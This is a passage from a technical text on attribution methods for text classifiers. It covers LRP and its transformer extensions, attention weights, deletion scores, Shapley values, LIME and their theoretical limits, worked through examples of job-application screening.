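| LRP with the constant shared | −1.50 | −0.60 | −2.10 | The filter's whole contribution |

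Deleting "certificate" from the application raised the score by 1.65 and deleting "no" raised it by 1.8, so the two words looked about equally important. LRP, however, ranks "no" far higher. It divides up the value of the winning phrase, regardless of which phrase would have won otherwise.

The rule produces very large shares when a unit's contributions nearly cancel out. For example, contributions of 5.00 and −4.99 sum to 0.01, so their shares are 500 and −499. Implementations therefore add a small number, ε, that moves the sum away from zero. Arras and colleagues used 0.01 for the newsgroup posts and 0.001 for the film reviews.

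Developers can also treat the constant differently. In their work on film reviews, Arras and colleagues included a switch that either shares the constant among the inputs or lets it keep its part of the relevance, and made the second setting the default. With it, "no" gets −1.35 and "certificate" −0.45, the same scores as with gradient times input. The scores match because, in a convolutional network like Kim's, LRP with a tiny ε and constants that keep their relevance is the same calculation as gradient times input. The two methods differ only when a developer changes a rule or the network contains other operations.

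The LSTM contains such an operation. It multiplies information by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the information passes through. Arras and colleagues gave all of the relevance to the information and none to the gate, reasoning that the gate had already reduced the amount that later layers could use. A word that affects the decision only by closing a gate therefore gets no relevance. The scores still reflected some of the effect of context. For the class "very negative", "n't" scored negative in "don't waste your money" but positive in "isn't funny". The top ten words for "very positive" included "funnier", "charm" and "gorgeous", but also "wall", which had appeared in the ranking by squared gradient too.

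### Relevance on padding

Sharing the constant equally has the awkward effect of assigning relevance to padding at the end of a short document. Suppose an application ends with "Criminal convictions: no", followed by padding, and the filter for missing qualifications covers "no" and one padding position. The word contributes 0.9, the padding contributes nothing because its embedding is all zeros, and the constant adds 0.2, for an activation of 1.1. Each position gets half of the constant, so the word is credited with 1.0 and the padding with 0.1. Multiplying by the output weight gives the word a relevance of −1.5 and the padding −0.15.

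Ordinary heat maps don't display padding, so the visible scores would no longer add up to the class score. The discrepancy is larger when max-pooling selects a window that contains only padding.

| Rule for the constant | Credit to the word | Credit to the padding | Kept by the constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share it equally among all positions | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Let it keep its own part | 0.9 | 0 | 0.2 |
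| Leave it out when calculating shares | 1.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Share it equally among real words only | 1.1 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rules give the same result here because the window contains only one real word. If a second word contributed 0.3 and the third position were padding, leaving the constant out would credit the words with 1.05 and 0.35, while sharing it between them would give 1.0 and 0.4.

A mask in the network solves the problem only if it excludes every window that contains any padding. This window then couldn't be selected, so the filter's value would come from another phrase and the prediction itself might change. A mask that excludes only windows made entirely of padding changes neither the prediction nor the 0.1. Deleting the padding's score after the calculation removes it from the heat map but leaves the total wrong by 0.15.

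None of these rules would change the classifier's mistake of treating an innocent "no" as a missing qualification.

### Scoring phrases instead of words

The filter responded to "no certificate" as a phrase, so splitting its relevance between the two words is somewhat artificial. Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze (2020), in *Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets*, avoid the split by stopping the calculation at the n-grams that produced the pooled hidden features. They have also built a related convolutional network that predicts skills from CVs.

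Their method uses a version of LRP to score each pooled feature, then looks up the n-gram that produced the feature's highest value. If several filters selected the same n-gram, its score is the sum of their relevances. "No certificate" would keep its full −2.1. One disadvantage is that n-grams can overlap. Their film-review model had 40 filters each for single words, pairs and runs of three. In the product review "great pocket pc phone combination", both "great" and "great pocket pc" have scores, so no single number describes "great".

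For networks that choose among classes with a softmax (a function that turns class scores into probabilities adding up to 1), Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze also subtract an n-gram's average contribution to the other classes. This makes sense because a softmax probability depends on how far one class score is above the others. "Great" contributed 0.0822 to the positive class and −0.0971 to the negative class, a difference of about 0.179. "Great pocket pc" contributed slightly less to the positive class, 0.0789, but −0.1132 to the negative class, so it ranks first with a difference of about 0.192.

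They then look for n-grams that mattered to the final decision. An n-gram is necessary if the predicted class changes when the program switches off every filter that selected it. A set of n-grams that favour the class is sufficient if the prediction stays the same when the program switches off all other favourable n-grams but leaves the unfavourable ones active. One model, trained on only 2,250 sentences, classified "Not frightening in the least and very realistic" as negative, and "not" was necessary for that result. Without "not", the model classified the sentence as positive because of "very realistic". Some decisions have no necessary n-gram, because other phrases would have been enough to produce the same class.

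Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze changed LRP because they thought it could give relevance scores the wrong sign. In their example, a unit receives contributions of −3, 2, 1 and −1, which add up to −1. Dividing each by the sum gives shares of 3, −2, −1 and 1, so the input that lowered the sum most has the largest positive share. They propose dividing instead by the sum of the absolute values, 7, which gives shares of −3/7, 2/7, 1/7 and −1/7.

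But a share isn't yet a relevance score, because LRP multiplies it by the relevance of the unit. Whether the signs come out wrong depends on that relevance:

| Contribution | Old share × raw score (−1) | Old share × probability (0.27) | New share × raw score (−1) | New share × probability (0.27) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −3 | 0.81 | 0.43 | −0.12 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.54 | −0.29 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.27 | −0.14 | 0.04 |
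| −1 | −1 | 0.27 | 0.14 | −0.04 |

If the calculation starts from the raw class score of −1, as Arras and colleagues recommend, the two minus signs cancel and the old rule returns the original contributions, while the new rule reverses all their signs. If the calculation starts from a probability, such as the 0.27 that a logistic function gives for −1, the old rule gives the wrong signs because a probability is never negative, and the new rule corrects them. Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze start from the network's output, including the final activation function, so the problem occurs in their set-up. It doesn't arise inside a network that turns negative values into zero, because a unit with a negative sum outputs zero, contributes nothing to the next layer and has no relevance to pass back.

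Another drawback is that the new shares no longer add up to one. In the example they add up to −1/7, so the scores no longer divide up the class score. The loss is also uneven. A unit with contributions of 5 and −4 passes on a ninth of its relevance in total, while a unit whose contributions all have the same sign passes on everything. In a network with several layers, this reduces the scores of words that reached the output through units with conflicting evidence. The benefit is that no share can exceed 1, so near-zero sums no longer produce enormous scores.

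Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze support the change with only one example sentence, which is weak evidence. In that sentence, the signs of their relevance scores agree with those of LIME, a method that deletes words and observes the effect, while standard LRP gives some words different signs. Starting from the raw class score would have been a simpler fix, and it keeps the total relevance unchanged.

### Extending the rules to transformers

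A transformer contains several operations that the proportional rule was not designed for. Self-attention computes a matching score for each pair of tokens and applies a softmax to turn these scores into attention weights. It then mixes the tokens' values, which are lists of numbers computed from each token, in proportion to these weights. The network therefore multiplies weights by values, and because both depend on the text, LRP needs a rule for dividing credit between them.

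Early attempts solved only part of the problem. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used LRP to rank attention heads, the parallel copies of self-attention within a layer, but did not trace relevance back to the words. In 2022, Ali and colleagues proposed a fuller version, now known as CP-LRP, which treats the attention weights as fixed and passes all the relevance to the values. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations also left out the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately after the blending.

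*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) derives rules for the whole network. Suppose an upper layer computes one number for "certificate" by adding 60 percent of a value of −2.0 from "no" to 40 percent of a value of 0.5 from "certificate" itself. The result is −1.2 + 0.2 = −1.0. Suppose its relevance is also −1.0.

CP-LRP gives −1.2 to the value from "no" and +0.2 to the value from "certificate". AttnLRP divides each product equally between its two factors. The values receive −0.6 and +0.1, and so do the two attention weights. The relevance of the weights then passes back through the softmax:

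relevance of a raw matching score = raw score × (relevance of its weight − weight × total relevance of all the weights)

Raw scores of 0.4 and 0 produce weights of about 0.6 and 0.4. The first raw score receives a relevance of 0.4 × (−0.6 + 0.3) = −0.12, and the second receives none. So only −0.12 of the −0.5 that entered the softmax reaches the raw scores, and the remaining −0.38 goes to a hidden constant. Achtibat and colleagues argue that this is justified because a softmax produces equal weights even when all the raw scores are zero, so part of its output doesn't come from the input. They count the remaining relevance as held by the constant rather than lost, but the word scores may not add up to the class score as a result.

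The relevance that does pass through is again split equally between the two tokens whose comparison produced the matching score. AttnLRP can therefore credit a word for directing attention to another word, which CP-LRP cannot do at that step.

Transformers also normalise each token's list of numbers by dividing it by a measure of its spread. A simple linear approximation of this step would assign about 99 percent of the relevance to a constant term. Achtibat and colleagues therefore follow Ali and colleagues in treating the divisor as fixed, and pass the relevance back unchanged. They do the same for functions with one input and one output, such as the one that turns negative values into zero.

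These rules don't cover position, but in BERT some of the relevance that reaches the bottom of the network belongs to the position codes rather than the words. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) divide this relevance in proportion to what the word and the position code each contribute to the input. If an input number of 0.5 consists of 0.3 from the word and 0.2 from the position code, the word gets 60 percent of the relevance and the position code gets 40 percent. They prove that ignoring the position code's share breaks the rule that relevance must add up.

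Many newer models use rotary position information instead. In every layer, they rotate the lists that self-attention compares, and the angle depends on each token's position. Bakish and colleagues collect the relevance of these rotations separately for each layer and add it to the word's score. In perturbation tests on film reviews with Meta's language model LLaMA 2, position relevance alone reached 0.771, close to AttnLRP's 0.779, and the two combined reached 0.796.

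The combined score has two drawbacks for job applications. It doesn't show whether "certificate" scored highly because of the word itself or because of its position in the text, so a developer would do better to display the word and position scores separately. Bakish and colleagues also keep only the positive parts when they compute the final score, so their heat maps can't show which words counted against an applicant.

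A more basic objection is that AttnLRP scores depend on how a programmer arranges the calculation. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the program multiplies 2 by 3 first, the rule of equal halves gives the three factors 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6. The scores change even though the product is still 24 and setting any factor to zero still removes all of it. Integrated gradients doesn't have this weakness, because it depends only on what the network outputs for each input.

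You et al. then built two small image classifiers that computed the same function in a different order. AttnLRP's scores for the two had a correlation of 0.79, although identical functions should have given 1. Unlike an ordinary transformer, these classifiers had no softmax, which prevents a programmer from simply changing the order of multiplication. The result shows a flaw in the rule, but not how much that flaw distorts the scores of a real text classifier. Achtibat et al.'s formula would give each factor 8 if the program treated the product of three factors as a single operation. You et al. similarly suggest applying rules to larger blocks of the network, but they didn't test this.

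They also measured how closely the scores from each version of LRP correlated with the effect of masking one word at a time in BERT. On short film-review sentences, the correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On full-length reviews, the two were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. Holding the attention weights fixed helped most in the middle and later layers. Integrated gradients had a correlation of about zero on both collections, so a method can give equivalent networks the same scores and still disagree with masking. Achtibat and colleagues had found that AttnLRP did better than CP-LRP in deletion tests on larger models. A developer can't assume that either version suits a particular screening model without testing it on that model.

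Recent work has made LRP easier to apply, though not necessarily more faithful. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) describes software that attaches a rule to each elementary operation in a network, such as an addition or a multiplication, so developers don't need to write new rules for each network design. The software works backwards from the output, normally processing an operation only after relevance has arrived from every later step that used its result. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), a paper on forecasting models, computes LRP in a single backward pass as input times a modified gradient. This is equivalent to LRP with the ε rule except for a rescaling in each layer, so the totals can differ. To summarise a whole model, the paper averages the absolute values of the scores over many examples, which discards the signs.

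### Attention weights as scores

Self-attention assigns a weight to every pair of tokens, and researchers soon began to use these weights as explanations. A heat map of the weights needs no backward pass. But a large weight doesn't necessarily mean that a word was more important. For example, "no" may not be the more important word even if 60 percent of the new numbers for "certificate" came from it.

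The attention weight doesn't measure what the network took from the word. If the value from "no" had been 0 instead of −2.0, its weight would still have been 60 percent, but the word would have contributed nothing. Attention weights are also never negative, and they are the same whether the output being explained is "invite" or "reject". Attention rollout, a method from 2020, multiplies the weights through all the layers to connect the output with the original tokens, but it still leaves out the values and the feed-forward blocks.

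Jain and Wallace made the best-known objection in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They found that attention weights often disagreed with gradient-based scores, and that they could often substitute very different attention weights while keeping the prediction nearly the same. They argued that if two incompatible heat maps fit the same decision, there is little reason to treat either as the explanation.

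Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). Jain and Wallace had chosen the substitute weights separately for each text, after training, whereas a working model must produce its weights for every text from one set of learned parameters. A second possible explanation also doesn't prove the first one false. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed tests for when attention weights are informative, and the results varied by task.

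The reply weakens the argument from substitute weights, but it doesn't make raw attention a relevance score. Achtibat and colleagues cite Wiegreffe and Pinter to support their view that attention alone is inadequate. Attention weights show where a layer took its information from, so a developer can use them to check whether "certificate" was combined with the "no" before it. To find out whether the combination helped or hurt the applicant, the developer also needs the values and the rest of the path to the class score.

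## Scores from removing words, and what can be proved about them

An employer that rents a screening service usually can't inspect the network's weights, but it can submit altered applications and compare the results. Several scoring methods need only that access. They remove words, run the classifier again and calculate each word's score from the changes in the output. For the hospital's linear classifier, they all score a word as its weight times its count, so "certificate" gets 0.9, but they give different scores for classifiers in which words interact.

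Suppose a company looking for Java programmers invites anyone whose score is above zero, and an applicant has written only "no java". The classifier gives these scores:

| Text | Classifier score |
|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 |
| java | 1 |
| no | 0 |
| no java | −1 |

### Deleting one word at a time

The simplest method deletes a word and measures the change:

word score = score of the full text − score of the text without the word

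"No" gets −1 − 1 = −2, and "java" gets −1 − 0 = −1. These scores add up to −3, although the application scores only 1 point less than an empty text. Deleting either word breaks up the phrase, so the method counts the phrase's full negative effect in both words' scores.

Words that provide the same evidence cause the opposite error. If a classifier adds 2 points when an application contains "nurse", "RN" or both, then deleting one word from an application that contains both doesn't change the total. Each word gets a relevance score of zero, although together they add 2 points.

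The method takes little compute, since an application with 300 different words needs only 301 runs of the classifier. It also works on longer passages. *A Framework for Explainable Text Classification in Legal Document Review* (Mahoney, Gronvall and colleagues, 2019) uses it to show lawyers why a classifier marked a document as relevant to a case. Mahoney and colleagues cut the document into overlapping snippets, usually of 50 to 200 words, and score each by the proportion of the document's score that is lost when they remove it. A snippet gets zero if removing it raises the document's score. They also try scoring each snippet on its own, which can give a very different result. For example, "java" scores 1 on its own, but its deletion score in "no java" is −1.

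### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members. For a text, the calculation starts with no words, adds them one at a time and records how much each one changes the classifier's score. A word's Shapley value is the average change it makes over all possible orders.

| Order | Change from "no" | Change from "java" |
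|---|---|---|
| "no" first | 0 | −1 |
| "java" first | −2 | 1 |
| Average | −1 | 0 |

The scores add up to −1, the difference between the full text and the empty one, because in every order the changes lead from one to the other. In the example with "nurse" and "RN", each word would get 1 point. The general formula is:

score of word i = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! ÷ d! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

Here d is the number of words, f is the classifier's score, and the sum covers every set S of words other than word i. The first bracket is the share of orderings in which exactly the words in S come before word i.

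Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four conditions: the scores add up to the total, two words with identical effects get equal scores, a word that never changes the result gets zero, and the scores for the sum of two classifiers are the sums of their separate scores. These conditions are reasonable for sharing out a total, but none of them requires a word's score to match the effect of deleting it.

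The exact calculation needs every combination of words. Ten words have 1,024 combinations, and 300 words have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. SHAP, a widely used tool that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, therefore estimates the values from a sample of these combinations.

The features that share the total don't have to be words. In *Explaining Neural NLP Models*, Mosca, Hermann and colleagues (2022) applied SHAP to a network that predicted engineering students' career goals from multiple-choice and free-text answers. For the goal of founding a company, the ten features with the largest scores all came from the multiple-choice questions. Mosca and colleagues point out that the text improved the predictions only slightly. But the network converted the text into many embedding numbers, each with its own score, so the text as a whole could have mattered more than any single score suggested.

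### LIME

LIME is the method that Ribeiro and colleagues used to find "Posting" in the classifier for atheist and Christian posts. It makes many copies of a document with random words missing, runs the classifier on each and fits a linear model to the results:

predicted score = constant + sum of the scores of the words present

The fitted word scores are the explanation. If the fit uses each of the four versions of "no java" once, with equal weight, the constant is 0.5, "no" gets −1 and "java" gets 0.

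| Text | Classifier score | LIME's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 0.5 |
| java | 1 | 0.5 |
| no | 0 | −0.5 |
| no java | −1 | −0.5 |

These are the Shapley values again, but the linear model is half a point off on every version, including the one the applicant submitted.

In practice LIME gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe the standard software. For each of 5,000 copies, it picks a random number of distinct words and deletes every occurrence of them. It then weights the copy by:

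weight = exp( −(1 − √share of distinct words kept)² ÷ 2ν² )

The bandwidth ν, 0.25 by default, controls how quickly the weight falls as more words are removed. For "no java", the full text has a weight of 1, each single word 0.50 and the empty text 0.0003. Refitting the four versions with these weights gives −2.00 for "no" and −1.00 for "java", the same scores as single deletion, because the empty text now has almost no effect on the fit.

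So a single setting decides whether "java" counts for nothing or for a full point against the applicant. Mardaoui and Garreau found a similar problem in a real document, where the word "came" had a negative score with a bandwidth near 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth. Random deletion also makes the scores vary from run to run. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME's variants, describes stability as one of the main problems the variants are meant to solve.

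### What a list of word scores leaves out

Adding "no" to an empty text changes nothing, but adding it to "java" lowers the score by 2. In a list of single-word scores, "no" has one number, so adding it must have the same effect on both texts. No choice of numbers can therefore reproduce all four classifier scores. An exact description needs a separate term for the pair:

score = 1 × (java present) + 0 × (no present) − 2 × (both present)

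The −2 is the interaction between the two words. Shapley values split it equally, which changes their scores from 0 and 1 to −1 and 0. Single deletion assigns the full −2 to each word. Scoring every pair separately would preserve this information, but an application with 300 different words has 44,850 pairs, and some interactions involve three or more words.

Leaving out the interaction can mislead an applicant. A second classifier that subtracts 1 for "no" and ignores "java" would also have Shapley values of −1 and 0 for the words in "no java". If the applicant deleted "no", the score would rise to 1 with the original classifier, enough for an interview, but only to 0 with the second, which would still mean rejection. Nobody could tell from the Shapley values which would happen.

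### The smallest set of words that changes the decision

Martens and Provost's *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* uses sets of words instead of scores. A set explains a decision if removing all of its words changes the class and removing only some of them does not. For "no java", the only such set is "no". For the nurse's application, there are three sets of one word each, "ward", "nurse" and "certificate", because removing any one of them brings the score below zero.

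Checking every combination would take too long, so Martens and Provost use a search that follows the score:

1. Remove each word on its own and record any that changes the class.
2. Take the combination that has moved the score furthest towards the other class without changing it, and try adding each remaining word.
3. Skip any combination that contains a set already found.
4. Repeat up to a fixed number of times, 30 by default.

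They prove that this search finds the smallest possible set of words whose removal changes the class, provided the classifier is linear and its features are zero for absent words and positive for present ones. Removing words then lowers the score by the sum of their contributions, so removing the words with the largest contributions lowers it at least as much as removing any other group of the same size. If the search has to remove five words to change the class, removing any four would not have changed it. The proof doesn't extend to non-linear classifiers. With "nurse" and "RN", for example, removing either word alone has no effect, so the score doesn't lead the search to try removing both.

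Martens and Provost tested the search on web pages that advertisers might want to avoid. Their data contained 25,706 pages, half of them with adult content, and a vocabulary of 73,730 words. They used the search to explain why two support vector machines (a common type of classifier) had marked pages as adult, with a limit of 30 words per set.

| | Linear classifier | Non-linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
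| Classification accuracy | 96.2% | 93.3% |
| Pages explained | 84% | 82% |
| Average size of the smallest set | 15.1 words | 11.1 words |
| Average time to find the first set | 3 seconds | 169 seconds |

The pages the search couldn't explain often had so much evidence for the adult class that removing 30 words didn't change their classification. Mistakes were easier to explain. For pages that the linear classifier had wrongly marked as adult, the search succeeded 90.3 percent of the time and needed only 9.2 words on average. The classifier would have labeled one such page correctly without the words "searches" and "airline", so a developer would know to examine those words. By contrast, a general list of the classifier's highest-weighted words would have needed more than two thousand entries to explain half of the adult pages.

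A document usually has several minimal sets, and they don't show how much each word contributed. They also suit some decisions better than others. Martens and Provost explain why a document received a class of interest, such as "adult", and treat explaining why a document didn't receive it as a different problem, because a page can fail to qualify by containing none of the many possible kinds of evidence. Many rejected applications probably resemble such pages. If the classifier rejected someone for lacking a nursing certificate, removing words from the application would not reveal this. Deletion can only find words that outweighed the evidence in the applicant's favour. In all 46 adult pages that the linear classifier had missed, the search found words that outweighed the evidence for "adult", among them "blog" and "policy".

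### What stands in for a missing word

Removing a word from a bag of words sets its count to zero. For a network that processes text in order, removing a word means either putting something in its place or joining the text on either side.

| Stand-in | Question that the score answers | Possible distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | What if the applicant had left the word out? | Neighbouring words form new phrases, and later words move up |
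| A vector of zeros | What if this position had an empty embedding? | The network may never have processed such an input |
| A padding token | What if the text had an unused position here? | The result depends on whether the mask excludes it |
| A mask token | What if there were a word here, but the classifier couldn't tell which? | Training on applications may not have included this token |
| A sampled word | What if the applicant had written something else here? | The score depends on the alternatives |

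The mask token comes from models such as BERT, which were originally trained largely to guess the words it replaced. Many LIME implementations use a similar token for unknown words.

Replacing a word with sampled words produces natural sentences but changes the comparison. Suppose the likely alternatives to "no" are "basic" and "advanced", and the classifier gives "basic java" 1 point and "advanced java" 3. Their average is 2, so "no" scores −3 instead of the −2 it got from deletion, because the applicant is now compared with people who claim to know Java.

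Sampling can also give relevance to a word that the classifier ignores. Suppose a classifier uses "nurse" and ignores "RN", but nearly everyone who writes "RN" also writes "nurse". If the program chooses stand-ins that fit the words it has kept, every copy that keeps "RN" will probably get "nurse" back and score higher, so "RN" will appear to help the applicant. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites two earlier papers that found this fault in one version of SHAP. Sampling each word independently avoids the fault, but produces combinations that no applicant would write.

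Integrated gradients also requires choosing a reference input, because its path has to start from one. Bilodeau and colleagues tried two on tabular data, setting every feature to its average in one and to its minimum in the other. The average was generally the worse choice for the questions they tested, but they saw no way to know this in advance without detailed knowledge of the data and the model.

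### What LIME converges to on text

Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME's scores converge to fixed values as the number of copies grows. The linear fit depends only on averages over the copies, such as how often two words both remain and the classifier's average score when they do. These averages stabilise by the law of large numbers, so LIME's scores do too. The theorem assumes that the classifier's output has upper and lower limits and that LIME doesn't preselect words, though the software often does.

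The guarantee is weak in practice. The number of copies it requires grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and with exp(10 ÷ ν²). The exponential term alone is about 10⁶⁹ at the default bandwidth. The evidence that 5,000 copies are enough therefore comes from experiments. In 100 runs on each of two documents, with 29 and 35 distinct words, the scores stayed close to the predicted values.

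The limit has a simple form for a long document when the bandwidth is large enough to give all copies nearly equal weight:

LIME score of a word ≈ 3 × (average classifier score of copies that keep the word − the mean of these averages over all words)

The limit also satisfies Shapley's condition on sums, so when a classifier adds up several rules, each word's score is the sum of its scores under those rules. A rule that adds 1 point when a certain word is present gives that word a score of 1 and every other word about 0. A rule that adds 1 point only when two words are both present gives each of them about 0.5. The Java classifier adds 1 point for "java" and subtracts 2 for the pair "no" and "java", so in a long application "java" scores about 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0 and "no" scores about −2 × 0.5 = −1. These match the scores in the two-word example, so those scores were not caused by the example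 being short.

For a linear classifier that uses tf-idf, the result is reassuring:

LIME score ≈ 1.36 × weight × tf-idf value

This is the linear classifier's own relevance score, multiplied by a constant. The 1.36 arises because the software rescales each document's tf-idf values so that their squares add up to 1, so when LIME deletes some words, the values of the others increase. The approximation assumes that no word makes up a large part of the document. The factor is the same for every word, so it doesn't change how the words rank, but the scores no longer add up to the classifier's score.

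### Attention, gradients and LIME in one small network

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, extended this analysis to a transformer simple enough to solve. It has one layer of self-attention with several heads, followed by a weighted sum. For each head, the formulas for a word's score are:

- Attention: the attention weight alone.
- Gradient: attention weight × the output's sensitivity to the word's value, plus a term for how a change in the word would redirect attention.
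- LIME: a constant × (the word's attention weight × value − the stand-in's attention weight × value), with each value already multiplied by the output weights.

Suppose a word has an attention weight of 0.02 and a value of −5.0, and the unknown-word token that replaces it would have a weight of 0.01 and a value of −1.0. The word contributes −0.10 and the token would contribute −0.01, so LIME's score is proportional to the difference, −0.09. The attention score is 0.02, which doesn't show that the word counted against the document. In a film review that Lopardo and colleagues analysed, every method gave "questionable" a score that was large in magnitude, but only LIME and gradient times input made it negative. The attention scores ranked "popular" first.

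Under the formula, a word's score also depends on the stand-in. If the unknown-word token would contribute −0.10 too, LIME gives the word a score of zero, even though the word lowered the classifier's score.

LIME's formula is approximate. It assumes that every word in the document is different and that the document is long, but much shorter than the network's maximum length. This network has no mask, so padding, which has the same embedding as the unknown-word token, takes part in the attention calculation. Most of the attention therefore goes to padding, and replacing a few words hardly changes the weights of the rest. The words' contributions add up, so LIME's linear model can fit them. A masked network with many layers doesn't have this property, and Lopardo and colleagues warn that the approximation errors could grow from layer to layer. Their results support the case against using raw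 attention as a relevance score, but don't show that LIME is accurate for BERT.

### Equal scores for classifiers that behave differently

The two classifiers with the same Shapley values for "no java" illustrate a problem that Bilodeau and colleagues proved occurs in a wide range of models. Their theorem covers scoring methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the document and its output for the reference input (or its average output over several reference inputs). A method is linear if, when features contribute separately to the model's output, each feature's score depends only on its own contribution. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both conditions.

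Suppose two classifiers score years of experience separately from everything else, and an applicant has five years. Classifier A adds 0.2 points for each year. Classifier B adds 0.5 for each of the first three years and subtracts 0.25 for each year after that. Both give 1 point for five years and 0 for none. If the reference input has zero years, any complete and linear method must give experience a score of 1 under either classifier. But a sixth year would raise the applicant's score by 0.2 under A and lower it by 0.25 under B.

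The proof generalises this construction. It fixes how the model behaves near the applicant's value, then changes the function between that value and the reference input to give the feature any desired score. Two models can therefore behave in opposite ways near the applicant and still give the feature the same score. Suppose someone uses the score alone to guess whether more experience would help. If their rule is right at least 80 percent of the time for every model in which more experience helps, it can't guarantee being right more than 20 percent of the time for models in which more experience hurts, which is no better than guessing "helps" at random 80 percent of the time.

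The theorem assumes that the model is flexible enough to behave in this way, as ordinary neural networks are, and that the reference input lies outside the range of values in question. It also assumes continuous features, though Bilodeau and colleagues say the same proof would work for features with more than a few distinct values.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and Bilodeau and colleagues accept that training may never produce such awkward models, so they also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of five data tables (one about credit approval) and three image collections. They then used the scores to guess whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method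 did well on images.

None of the experiments used text, and the theorem doesn't clearly apply to words, which are either present or absent. But Shapley values have a similar weakness for such words. A word's Shapley value averages its effect over every combination of the other words, and its effect on the full application is only one part of that average. The other parts can offset it, as they did for "java", which had a deletion score of −1 but a Shapley value of 0. Integrated gradients works with embeddings, which are continuous, but few applicants want to know what would happen if one number in an embedding rose slightly.

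The theorem leaves several uses of relevance scores unaffected. Complete scores still correctly divide up the difference in the classifier's output between an application and the reference input, if that is all the user wants to know. In a linear classifier, they also predict what happens when a feature changes. Gradients give the effect of very small changes. The theorem only limits what people can conclude from scores alone, so a developer can still use them to choose which words to test.

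Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing a model by changing the input and running it again. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs were enough to detect more than 90 percent of cases in which a model was sensitive to small changes in ten continuous features, with no false alarms. Words are much easier to test, since deleting one takes a single extra run.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs small models whose exact SHAP scores are misleading about which features matter, so a better approximation wouldn't help. These examples prove that the fault is possible, but they don't show how common it is in trained text classifiers. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers features that often occur together, such as "nurse" and "RN". Two training runs may produce equally accurate classifiers, one relying mainly on "nurse" and the other on "RN",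 and a single ranking of the words can't be faithful to both. The paper proposes averaging the scores over many trained models, which makes the ranking more stable. The averaged scores would help an employer who wants to know which words generally predict an interview, but a rejected applicant needs the scores from the classifier that made the decision.

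## Tests of word scores on models

Researchers test a network's word scores indirectly, because nobody knows the correct scores for an ordinary document. They delete the highest-scoring words and measure how much worse the classifier gets, plant a word that they know decides the class, or compare the top words from several methods. No scoring method has come out best across these tests. The ranking changes with the network, the task and how the developer sets up the method.

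### Deleting the highest-scoring words

Arras and colleagues ran an early deletion test on text, using their convolutional network that sorted newsgroup posts into twenty topics. They took the 4,963 test posts with at least 100 tokens and deleted up to 50 words from each by setting the words' embeddings to zero. They ordered the deletions by LRP, which divides up the class score, and separately by squared gradients. For comparison, they also deleted random words and averaged ten runs.

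The follow-up by Arras and colleagues extended the test to three experiments:

| Posts at the start | Words deleted first | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Classified correctly | Highest scores for the true class | Fell fastest with LRP, then squared gradients, then random deletion |
| Classified wrongly | Lowest scores for the true class | Rose most with LRP, and less with squared gradients than with random deletion |
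| Classified wrongly | Highest scores for the class the network had wrongly chosen | Rose most with LRP |

LRP therefore found words that had pushed the network toward the wrong class as well as words that had pushed it toward the right one. Squared gradients could hardly have done well in the experiment that deleted the lowest-scoring words first, because they are never negative. Their lowest values mark words that barely affect the output, and deleting those words has even less effect than deleting words at random.

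The comparison also omits gradient times input, an obvious alternative that gives signed scores and, in a convolutional network of this kind, is nearly the same calculation as LRP. The results are good evidence that dividing up the class score finds influential words better than measuring steepness does, at least in this network, but they don't show that LRP beats gradient methods in general.

Arras and colleagues repeated the tests with filters of different widths. Networks whose filters covered two or three words lost accuracy faster than a network whose filters covered one, probably because deleting a word also disrupts the phrases around it. Part of the drop therefore comes from disrupted phrases, although it counts in the test as the effect of single words.

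### Odd words and "explanatory power"

Arras and colleagues compared their network and linear classifier by their most relevant words. They didn't run the deletion test on the linear classifier, since removing a word from a word count isn't comparable to setting an embedding to zero. For the space newsgroup, the network's list began with "spacecraft" and "orbit". The linear classifier's top twenty included "pat", "henry" and "nicho". "Nicho" occurred in only nine training posts, all of them about space, and 79.1 percent of the 201 occurrences of "henry" were in the space group. In one post, the linear classifier also gave "the", "is" and "of" large scores for or against medicine, and counted "sickness" as evidence against it.

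Arras and colleagues conclude that the network is, subjectively, better suited to identifying relevant words, which is a judgement about plausibility. But "Henry" did count towards the space class in the linear classifier, so that classifier's word scores correctly exposed a fault that a developer would want to know about.

They also proposed a number for a classifier's "explanatory power". The calculation for the network goes as follows:

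1. Score the words of each test post for the class that the network predicted.
2. Multiply each word's embedding by its relevance and add up the results, which gives one summary list of numbers per post.
3. Classify half of the posts by finding the most similar summaries in the other half and letting them vote.
4. Repeat this for ten random splits and report the best average accuracy over different numbers of voters.

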